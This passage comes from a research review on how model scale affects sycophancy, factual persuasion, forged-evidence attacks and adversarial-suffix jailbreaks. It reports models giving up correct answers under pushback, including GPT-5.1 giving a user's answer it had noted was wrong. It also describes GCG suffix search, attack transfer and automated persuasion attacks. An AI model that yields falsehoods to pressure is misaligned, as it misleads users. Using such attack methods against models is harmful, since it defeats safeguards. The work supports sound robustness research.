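where *a* is the share of questions the model first gets right, *c* is the recovery rate and *k* is the flip rate. Objections raise accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 50% when the two rates are equal. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and both rates are 20%. It loses 180 correct answers and repairs 20 wrong ones. At the rates in the table, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model would lose accuracy on any set of questions where it started above about 60%.

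The recovery rates are also less certain than the flip rates. Aamir and Bin Adil kept only questions for which the response contained an accepted answer, then had a judge model regrade those responses. The "wrong" first answers therefore appear to be cases where the judge disagreed with the first check. There were only 120 to 224 such conversations per model, and some recoveries may be correct answers that the judge had first marked wrong. The Llama models are also related, since Meta made the two smaller ones by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter version and training them further.

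The length of the reply a model can write can also change the result. Lee objected to answers from four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, then let the models write either a short or long reply before choosing a final answer. The table shows multiple-choice results for two Qwen3 models.

| Model | Maximum reply | Flip rate | Recovery rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
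| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With short replies, the larger model seemed less robust, giving up 13.0% of its correct answers while the smaller one gave up 8.4%. With long replies, the two rates were almost the same. A test that cuts replies off could therefore show inverse scaling that disappears when models can finish. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model never changed its answer when it had no reply before the final answer, but it gave up 19.7% of its correct answers when it could reply at length. Lee used a single objection and compressed versions of the models, so the exact rates may not apply to other settings.

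### Evidence against a simple trend

Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, found a case where the stronger model gave in more often. Each prompt included a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated. On the 100 longest problems from a set of school mathematics questions, GPT-5.1 gave the user's wrong answer 8 times, and GPT-3.5 never did. But on 500 problems from the wider set, GPT-5.1 followed the wrong answer in 11.4% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in at least 24%, depending on the prompt.

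Chang argues that following a wrong hint on a hard problem takes skill, because the model has to construct a plausible route from its own reasoning to the hint. The eight failures fit this explanation poorly, because in each one GPT-5.1 worked out the correct answer, noted that the user was wrong, and then gave the user's answer anyway. The same pattern could appear if the program that extracts answers picked up a number the model had only mentioned. Lee often saw this kind of error in pilot runs.

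GPT-5.1 also followed the hint slightly less often on the hard problems than on the easier ones, so the reversal happened because GPT-3.5's rate fell to zero. GPT-3.5 solved only 43 of the hard problems, while GPT-5.1 solved 76, so GPT-3.5 had far fewer correct answers to give up. Chang also counted matches with the hint over all 100 problems, not just those that each model could solve without it. The result is good evidence that strong models can still follow wrong hints, but weak evidence that greater ability makes them do so.

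Other evidence also suggests that a model's ability is a poor guide to how well it resists wrong suggestions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises accompanied by wrong suggestions. Every model lost accuracy, and the size of the loss was only weakly related to its accuracy without suggestions. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers but became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a mistaken solution written by another model.

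Which model is most sycophantic may depend on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured eleven frontier models on short moral scenarios. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Some objections asserted the opposite judgment, and others only questioned the model's answer. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the rankings under these two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Asserting the opposite judgment increased GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its judgment by 38.1 points, while only questioning its answer increased it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. The rankings agreed more when models had to answer yes or no.

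The moral scenarios have no agreed correct answers, so these changes do not show a model giving up a correct answer. A separate arithmetic test by Huang and Zhang shows that similar changes can have different causes. Under most civil objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing new work, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. The developers do not publish the sizes of these models, so the results do not directly test the effect of scale.

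Newer models are not clearly less sycophantic either. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 54 models from eight companies the same 60 messages from users who were leaning toward a particular decision. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no statistically significant trend among models released since 2024. The study measured one-sided advice, which a model can give without saying anything false.

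### The capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked inside the models for a sign of giving in. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a behavior sometimes corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers describe. Earlier researchers had found such a direction for refusal. Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the numbers just before each model replied to an objection, then averaged the difference in those numbers between cases where the model gave up a correct answer and cases where it kept the same answer.

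They then tested how well this direction predicted the outcome on questions not used to calculate it. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the model gave up its answer lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case where it kept it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They had set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction. All five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer scored below that. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 0.778 and 0.720, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.710.

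The direction could predict flips without helping to cause them, so it was removed from three models while they were running. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the flip rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so the direction accounts for about a quarter of that model's flips. Removing it had no clear effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, where the direction had failed the test, or in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where it had barely passed.

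The direction also probably doesn't explain why larger models recover more often. The ratio of flips to recoveries fell smoothly as models grew, but the direction did not become usable until somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Part of the signal may come from the wording of the objections, because each comparison between giving in and holding firm used two different kinds of objection.

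Lee tested whether giving up correct answers and fixing wrong ones share an internal signal. He trained a simple classifier to distinguish wrong answers that a model would fix from those it would keep, and applied it to correct answers. When replies were cut short, the classifier helped predict which correct answers the model would give up. When models could reply in full, adding the classifier to the model's confidence in its first answer did not improve the prediction. A model without room to reason may therefore have a general tendency to change its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

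### Why a model should sometimes change its answer

A model that always repeated its first answer would have a flip rate of zero, but it would also keep every mistake. Lee came close to producing such a model by adjusting the internal state of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 when the model had no room to reason. The flip rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the recovery rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not change.

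*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes giving in to an objection that contains no new information from correcting an error in response to evidence, and measures both in four open models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave up 70.5% of its correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one, compared with 17.1% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. When shown a reference note, Llama corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers and Qwen3 corrected 53.7%. Models of equal size can therefore differ widely in how often they give in, while responding to evidence at similar rates.

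Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence. Ma and colleagues trained the Llama model on examples of keeping a correct answer when a user pushes back. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced its rate of giving in by 32.9 points, but also reduced its rate of using a reference note to correct errors by 53.7 points. This trade-off is common, but on questions about less well-known people and works, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and increased corrections by 9.6. Training for both goals at once helped, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

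A useful test of scale would therefore measure both how often a model abandons correct answers without good reason and how often it corrects wrong answers when given evidence. A model that does well on both may still be vulnerable to an attacker who fabricates evidence.

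## Deliberate attempts to make a model state falsehoods

An adversary who wants a model to state a falsehood can go beyond simple objections by placing false statements in the prompt, forging evidence, arguing over several turns, or using a program to search for wording that produces errors. These attacks are the factual counterpart of jailbreaks. Some published comparisons find larger models more robust to them and others find larger models less robust, though some of the apparent reversals shrink or disappear after accounting for how the models answered before the attack.

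### False statements before the question

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested the cheapest of these methods, which is to put a false statement in front of the question. They took 3,462 facts, chose a false alternative to each, and expressed it in 19 ways, including plain assertion, hearsay and an appeal to authority. They counted only facts that a model got right without the statement. To count as following the falsehood, a model had to accept the false answer and also reject the true one when asked about each separately. Their measure is

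context-following rate = *C* / (*C* + *M*)

where *C* is the number of cases in which the model followed the false statement and *M* is the number in which it kept the true answer. This is close to the attack success rate, except that it leaves out inconsistent responses, such as saying yes to both answers.

Larger models tended to follow the false statement less often in Llama 3, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and in Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion. The smallest instruction-tuned Gemma followed it almost every time. Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed it at a high rate from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. The largest of these Qwen3 models uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the models differ less in computation than their sizes suggest, which may partly explain why the rate changed little with size.

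Increasing model size may also help less against an attacker who can choose the wording. In Gemma 3 and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the differences in results between types of wording grew with size. The average over all 19 types could therefore improve faster than the result for the most damaging type.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, covered a wider range of sizes, using seven Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For a token *t*, the pull of the added text is

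Δ<sub>*t*</sub> = logit(*t* with the added text) − logit(*t* without it)

If the prompt falsely says that the capital of Germany is Munich, Δ for "Munich" measures how much the statement raises the logit of that wrong answer. The average Δ for false statements fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. Relative to a token whose logit did not change, a Δ of 9.69 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 16,000, and a Δ of 2.30 by about 10.

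Random words, by contrast, affected larger models more. Placing an unrelated word such as "calculator" before the question raised that word's logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters showed the same two opposing trends. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at rejecting claims that conflict with what they know, but also better at copying patterns from the prompt, and that only the copying matters when the added text makes no claim. Whether size helps may therefore depend on how an attack works. But the models had only been pretrained, and the experiment measured changes in logits, not how often a correct answer became wrong.

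### Fabricated evidence

False claims can be presented with supporting evidence instead of as bare assertions. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into false claims at three levels of difficulty, from plain contradictions to subtle distortions. GPT-4.1 then drafted supporting evidence and revised it to remove conflicts with known facts. Seven models, including one tested both with and without reasoning, rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

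Wan and colleagues report "inverse scaling of robustness" because Qwen2.5-72B rated false claims 4.8% higher on average than Qwen2.5-32B did when both were given the evidence. The table compares ratings before the evidence with ratings after three rounds of rewriting.

| Claim difficulty | 32B, no evidence | 32B, with evidence | Rise | 72B, no evidence | 72B, with evidence | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
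| Easy | 1.20 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 3.18 | 1.51 |
| Medium | 1.83 | 3.58 | 1.75 | 2.41 | 3.72 | 1.31 |
| Hard | 1.90 | 3.69 | 1.79 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 1.29 |

The larger model, with 72 billion parameters, was more credulous overall but less affected by the attack. It rated the false claims about 35% higher before it saw any evidence, and the evidence raised its ratings by less at every level of difficulty. Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models attend more to material in the prompt and so give it more weight than what they learned in training. This comparison doesn't support that explanation, since the larger model's ratings moved less.

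Forgery quality mattered much more than the difference in model size. On hard claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence and 1.72 with first-draft forgeries, so the crude evidence made it slightly more skeptical. One round of rewriting raised the rating to 3.57, and three rounds to 3.91. A test that uses only crude forgeries would miss most of this vulnerability. In a separate test, forged evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's practical recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's.

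### Persuasion over several turns

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) argued with six models for up to four turns, using repetition and appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. After each turn they asked the original yes-or-no question again, but left this check out of the conversation history. The questions covered general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. The table gives robustness scores, where higher is better.

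| Questions | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 72B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.3, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 57.9% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 45.3% |
| Medical research | 28.8% | 17.2% | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| Hate speech | 61.1% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Average | 49.3% | 32.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |

The smaller Qwen model's average is 16.8 points higher than the larger one's, which Huang and colleagues treat as evidence that scale doesn't guarantee robustness. More than four fifths of the gap comes from the hate speech questions, which often depend on judgment. The larger Qwen model did slightly better on general facts. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on all three sets, but it also came from a later release.

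The smaller Qwen model's lead on hate speech also depended on the format of the test. When Huang and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence with each answer, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. In a version with a system prompt that assigned the model low self-esteem, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models scored 5.7% and 5.8%.

The scoring method could also favor weaker models, because Huang and colleagues count lost answers as a share of all questions rather than only those the model first answered correctly. A model that starts with 30 wrong answers out of 100 has only 70 correct answers to lose, so it can never score below 30%. They used GPT-4o to filter out uncertain questions, but this doesn't guarantee that each tested model knew the answers.

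*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring losses only among initially correct answers. It also tests whether models accept valid corrections. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the arguments for both true and false answers, using the same persuasive techniques. The table shows results on difficult multiple-choice questions after three turns, averaged over seven approaches.

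| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.3% | 34.2 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 96.4% | 25.1 points |
| Qwen2, 7B | 40.0% | 67.8% | 85.0% | 17.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 39.7% | 89.7% | 97.6% | 7.9 points |
| Llama 3, 8B | 36.5% | 95.2% | 98.3% | 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2.1 points |

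The last column, calculated from the previous two, roughly measures how much the truth of an argument affected whether the model accepted it. Llama 3.1 accepted nearly every argument, while GPT-4o accepted corrections much more often than misleading arguments. Confidence may explain part of the difference between the two acceptance rates, because models received corrections on questions they had answered wrongly and misleading arguments on questions they had answered correctly.

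GPT-4o kept more of its correct answers than GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI does not publish the size of either model. Qwen2.5 lost more correct answers than Qwen2 at the same size, so release date can matter here as well as scale.

Comparisons across families are even harder to interpret. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B was the most persuadable of four models, while Qwen3.5 9B was among the most resistant. Each model came from a different family, so training could explain the difference. Some of the claims were also overstated or absolute, and replacing such a claim with a milder one can be an improvement. By contrast, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were harder to persuade.

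### Appeals to authority

Robustness can also appear to fall and then rise again with size. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to rate climate scientists' confidence in 770 claims from US government assessments as very high, high, medium or low. In one condition, the user said that several researchers favored an extreme rating that contradicted the assessment.

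With only the claim and the appeal to authority, Gemma 3 scored 54.2% at 270 million parameters, zero at 1 billion and 4 billion, and 26.9% at 12 billion. Koneru and colleagues call this trend non-monotonic, meaning that robustness does not consistently rise or fall with size.

The smallest Gemma's result may not show resistance. The assessments rate 53.9% of the claims as high confidence, so a model that always answered "high" would score almost the same as this Gemma, which also scored 54.2% without pressure. The larger models' reported scores are more consistent with improvement. Qwen2.5 scored zero at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.4% at 7 billion and 36% at 32 billion.

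Adding genuine evidence to the prompt did not always help. Under the appeal to authority, Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 26.9% to 16.6% when the prompt included a summary of the evidence, and to 11.7% when it also described gaps in the research. Adding the assessment's explanation of its confidence rating raised the score to 47.3%, but that explanation uses the standard confidence terms, so it largely revealed the answer. Even with this explanation, Qwen2.5-32B scored only 66.5% under pressure.

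### Persuasion and compliance

The prompts in the climate experiment also included an instruction to rate the claim "accordingly", so a model could give the wrong rating because the argument persuaded it or because it followed the instruction. A persuaded model presents the falsehood as fact, while a model that is only complying produces it as requested, for example as part of a hypothetical scenario.

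Many tests mix attempts to persuade a model of a falsehood with instructions to accept one. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, commands to remember a false fact and requests to suppose it were among the most effective ways to make models follow it. But a model that accepts a supposition is often just cooperating with the request. Larger models usually follow instructions better, so a test that counts compliance as persuasion could make them look less robust when they have only become better at following instructions.

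In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026), an automated attacker had eight attempts to make a model give a chosen false answer to each of 50 factual questions. Each attempt was a new conversation, and the model had no memory of the earlier ones. The simplest version of the attack tried varied approaches at random and succeeded on 48 questions, or 96%. Versions that learned from earlier failures succeeded on 45 to 47.

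If the 50 questions were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the true success rate between about 86% and 99%. The sample is therefore large enough to show that this model was very vulnerable to this kind of attack, but not which version of the attack was best, since their results differed by at most three questions. It also can't give a general rate for factual knowledge, because Cai selected the questions from one dataset and some types of fact, such as locations, appeared too often. The success criterion also did not require the model to have answered correctly before the attack.

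Cai argues that a model with memory tends to repeat its earlier refusals, which hides its vulnerability to a fresh attempt. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because all five versions of the attack erased the target's memory. The 96% success rate also reflects eight attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 33% would be enough to produce that rate.

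For the simplest attack, a judge classified 84.7% of successful responses as persuasion and 15.3% as compliance. Some questions produced several successful responses, so the attack did not necessarily persuade the model on 84.7% of the 48 questions. DeepSeek-Chat was both the attacker and the target, and in Cai's default setup it was also the judge. In one example from a more complex version of the attack, the attacker proposed an unusual way of classifying religions, and the target gave the false answer that followed from it. The judge classified this as persuasion, but its explanation described the target as adopting the attacker's framing, which could count as compliance under Cai's rules.

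A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so persuasion in these tests lasts only as long as the conversation. Related questions can still help distinguish persuasion from compliance. A model that is only following an instruction to say that Munich is the capital of Germany may still place the German parliament in Berlin. The changes in advice that Wan and colleagues found are stronger evidence of persuasion than a rating alone, because the questions did not ask the model to repeat the false claim.

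### Reworded questions and optimized text

An attacker can also cause errors without arguing for anything false. In *The Illusionist's Prompt*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite TruthfulQA questions in more complex and less concrete language. A GPT-4o judge scored the factual errors in each response from 0 to 10.

| Model | Original question | Rewritten question | Increase |
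|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 3.89 | 6.09 | 2.20 (57%) |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 4.23 | 5.52 | 1.29 (30%) |
| GPT-4o | 2.94 | 4.78 | 1.84 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 2.45 | 4.13 | 1.68 (69%) |

Llama 2 had the largest increase in points, but Gemini 2.0 had the largest in proportion to its starting score. Neither ranking shows the effect of model size, because the test did not include two sizes from the same family. Some rewritten questions may also have changed meaning. The average similarity between rewritten and original questions was 0.66, on a scale where identical questions score 1 and random pairs scored 0.07.

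*SECA* (2025) checks meaning more strictly. It searches for rewordings of a question that raise the probability of a chosen wrong answer, and a second model rejects those that change the question's meaning. The attack increased errors across seven models and 16 academic subjects.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) adapts the same search to questions about a supplied text. An attack counts as successful if the model's answer was faithful to the text before the rewording but not after it. The table gives the attack success rates for three Llama 3 models.

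| Type of supplied text | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | 33.3% | 22.2% | 34.0% |
| General reference material | 24.4% | 31.2% | 20.4% |
| Deliberately false passages | 34.6% | 59.3% | 60.7% |

The rates have no consistent trend with size, even though the larger models were more accurate before the attack. But the range of sizes is narrow, and each test used at most 100 examples. More than half the failures from this attack on open models also involved the model declining to answer, because the search rewarded the response "Unable to answer". The rates therefore do not measure how often models stated falsehoods.

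Other attacks use automated search to find text to add to a question, as suffix attacks on classifiers and refusals do. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) built this text one token at a time, keeping the candidates that best served the attack. In human evaluations, the added text made the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna 1.5 give about 15% more incorrect outputs, and 22% of the model's outputs were irrelevant to the question.

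No study appears to have tested optimized text against factual answers across a wide range of model sizes. The Llama comparison by Sharma and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and measures faithfulness to a supplied text. Results for false statements cannot fill this gap, because optimized text can be meaningless, and greater knowledge might protect a model less against meaningless text than against false statements. Kukreja and colleagues found that random words affected larger models more.

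### When following false evidence is reasonable

Researchers disagree about whether a model should follow false text it is given. Sharma and colleagues count an answer as correct if it follows the supplied text, even when that text is deliberately false, while Wan and colleagues treat the same kind of response as a failure. A model that ignored every document that conflicted with its training would do well on Wan and colleagues' test, but it could never learn about a recent event or correct an outdated belief.

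Whether a document should change an answer depends on how sure the model was beforehand and how likely the document is to be genuine. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after = odds before × *P*(document | claim true) / *P*(document | claim false)

Suppose a model gives a claim about recent news a 20% chance of being true. An honest source would produce a certain document 95% of the time if the claim were true and 5% if it were false. If the model knows the source is honest, the document should raise its estimate to about 83%. If there is an even chance that the source is a forger who would produce the document either way, the estimate should rise only to about 32%. For a claim that starts at 0.1%, such as London being the capital of France, even a document from an honest source should raise the estimate to only about 2%.

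This suggests a way to separate the two kinds of failure. Giving up a well-established fact because of one document is a failure of factual robustness in the ordinary sense. But a model that accepts a convincing forgery about something it barely knew may have reasoned correctly after misjudging the source, which is a failure of source checking. If its first answer was correct, the attack still counts as a success under the definition used here, but training the model to resist arguments would be the wrong remedy. Experiments by Ma and colleagues showed that such training can also make models ignore genuine evidence.

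Many of the harder claims in the study by Wan and colleagues subtly distort news stories that a model may not know in detail, so they probably test source checking. Human experts judged 89.5% of the forged evidence credible, so the text often gave little sign of forgery. Wan and colleagues also added warnings in which another model described the intent behind the evidence. Warnings from GPT-4.1, which had also written the forgeries, lowered ratings of false claims by 31.8% on average, while warnings from Qwen2.5-72B lowered them by 11.0%.

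These results do not show that the models can recognize deception. In a separate check, GPT-5 correctly identified about 99% of the forged evidence as supporting its claim, but genuine evidence also supports its claim, so the check doesn't test whether a model can tell the two apart. The main results also cover only false claims, and a warning that made models equally doubtful of true ones would have little value. A better test would give a model both genuine and forged documents, on facts it knows well and facts it doesn't, and measure whether it changes its answer more often for the genuine ones. Larger models should have an advantage on well-known facts because they know more of them. On unfamiliar topics, a model may be unable to detect a good forgery from the text alone, so it would need outside information about the document's source.

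## Adversarial suffixes against classifiers and refusals

An adversarial suffix is text, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt to change the model's output. It often looks like gibberish and rarely changes what the right response is. For example, a spam email is still spam with a suffix added. Attackers can use the same kind of search against correct answers and refusals, so suffixes allow a more direct comparison of their robustness than methods designed for only one.

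To find a suffix, the attacker starts with arbitrary tokens, tries replacements and keeps those that make the chosen output more likely. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can use gradients to estimate which replacements would help most, then concentrate on those. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to find good replacements by trial and error.

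The developers of most leading commercial models keep the parameters secret, which rules out a direct white-box attack, but a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues searched for suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3 8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. As the search on the small model went on, the success rate on the larger one rose quickly and then leveled off.

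### Six classification tasks and one refusal task

Howe and colleagues (2025) attacked both classifiers and refusals, using Pythia models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. For the classification tasks, they replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 examples. The table gives the lowest accuracy they recorded for the smallest and largest Pythia models before any attack, and the number of search steps they allowed the white-box attack.

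| Task | What the model decides | Smallest model | Largest model | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| Film reviews | Whether a review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
| Password match | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| Word length | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Helpfulness | Which of two conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
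| Harmlessness | Which of two conversations is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

The refusal experiments tested the ordinary chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging whether each model had answered. Qwen2.5 was also tested on the spam and harmlessness tasks.

The white-box attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which changes one token of a ten-token suffix at each step. Howe and colleagues also ran two black-box attacks on classifiers, one that tried up to 1,280 random suffixes and one that used the token-by-token method of Sadasivan and colleagues. Howe's team chose a different attack budget for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, so the rates can be compared across model sizes within a task but not across tasks.

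These tasks have right answers, but they do not test factual recall. The prompt contains both passwords or both words, and judging a film review takes more knowledge of language than of the world. The results therefore show whether a model keeps a correct judgment, not whether it keeps a fact it learned in pretraining. On the helpfulness task, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of the "correct" answers under attack were probably close to guesses.

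### Results without adversarial training

Larger Pythia classifiers were more robust on average, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word length task. Results were similar for the black-box attacks, but size had a weaker effect.

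Chance could explain some of the reversals. In their 2024 preview, Howe and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from several points in the last 3% of pretraining and found large differences in robustness between models of the same size. These random differences could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. Pythia's developers pretrained each size only once, so the rise in attack success on spam is weak evidence that greater size reduces robustness. Over the whole range of sizes, spam results improved. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, co-author Gleave (2024) says attack success fell from roughly 90% to 10%, but calls this inefficient because it took a thousandfold increase in size.

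Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust than smaller ones on harmlessness, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that much of Qwen2.5's pretraining text came from larger models and that this made the small models as robust as the large ones on easy tasks.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similarly mixed pattern when it attacked reward models, which score the quality of a language model's responses during training. Of three reward models from the same series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased.

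In this study, GCG's success rate against the Qwen2.5 chat models fell with every increase in size, counting only requests that a model had refused before the attack. Results on tasks with right answers were mixed. These findings conflict with the simple claim that scale makes correct answers more robust but not refusals.

The contrast may come from safety training, which the chat models had and the classifiers did not, rather than from any difference between answers and refusals. Howe and colleagues think this training explains the steady trend, because the curve resembles those of classifiers they had trained to resist attacks. But they did not compare chat models with and without safety training.

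The refusal trend also includes few models that refuse reliably. Only the models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all from one family, refused more than 90% of the requests before the attack. The smallest model refused little more than half, and a model that refuses so inconsistently may have only a slight preference for refusing even when it does. Its refusals would then be easy to overturn for the same reason that a lucky guess is.

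### How success grows with computation

The attacker's budget had a more regular effect than model size. For each model, Howe and colleagues plotted the odds of success against the computation spent on the attack, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. If *p* is the attack success rate and *C* is the computation, then

log<sub>10</sub>[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* log<sub>10</sub> *C* + *b*

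The slope *a* measures how much an attacker gains from spending more. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time against two models, one with a slope of 0.5 and the other with a slope of 0.25. If the attacker spends 100 times as much, the odds of success against the first model rise tenfold and the success rate reaches 53%. The odds of success against the second model roughly triple, and the success rate reaches only 26%. Two models that look equally robust under a small budget can therefore differ greatly under a large one.

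Each search step takes more computation on a larger model, so Howe and colleagues measured the attacker's computation as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain each model. Because all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, one step uses about the same fraction at every size. On this measure, larger models usually started out more robust and often had lower slopes. The exceptions were random suffixes on word length and the token-by-token method on spam, where attackers gained more from extra computation against larger models.

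Larger Pythia models took more search steps to break than smaller ones, whereas Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took similar numbers.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model, then training it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs. Howe and colleagues repeated four steps:

1. They attacked a random sample of the training data, which gave 200 new attacked examples per round.
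2. They added these to a pool of earlier attacked examples, each with its correct label.
3. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, mixing clean data with attacked examples from the pool. They favored attacked examples that were recent or that the model still found difficult.
4. They saved the model and began the next round with a stronger attack, increasing the search from 8 steps at the start to 64 at the end.

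The clean examples keep the model from forgetting its original task, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. This may be because they learn a more general lesson from each example. In the 2024 preview, Howe and colleagues suggested that a large model might learn to ignore suspicious tokens at the end of a prompt, while a small one learns about particular suffixes.

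Larger models still needed more computation, because both the attack and the training run the whole model many times. The largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Howe and colleagues trained the largest for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, but by a rough calculation the largest used more than 100 times as much computation. A developer with limited computing power might therefore do better to train a small model for many rounds. If attacked examples are scarce, for instance because human testers have to write them, the larger model has the advantage.

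Large and small models improved at similar rates. Where larger models were more robust at the start, they remained more robust, but the gap did not widen.

### Attacks that differ from the training

A deployed model will face attacks that its developers did not train it on. Howe and colleagues tested this by training Pythia models against adversarial suffixes, then inserting the adversarial text 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end. Larger models kept most of their new robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The researchers tested text at the beginning of the prompt only once per model because it took a lot of compute, but no model of any size was reliably protected. The models may have learned to resist strange text only near the end of a prompt.

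Training against GCG also protected models of every size against the weaker token-by-token attack. But when the training used random suffixes and the test used GCG, smaller models benefited more than larger ones. GCG's success rate against the smaller models fell from above 95% to below 75%. The 2024 preview had instead reported that only the larger models benefited, so it is unclear how size affects the transfer of robustness from weak attacks to strong ones.

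Suffix length matters too, because a longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to adjust. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests that carried GCG suffixes. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%. Their theory predicts that vulnerability depends on the ratio

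√(suffix length in the attack) / (suffix length in training)

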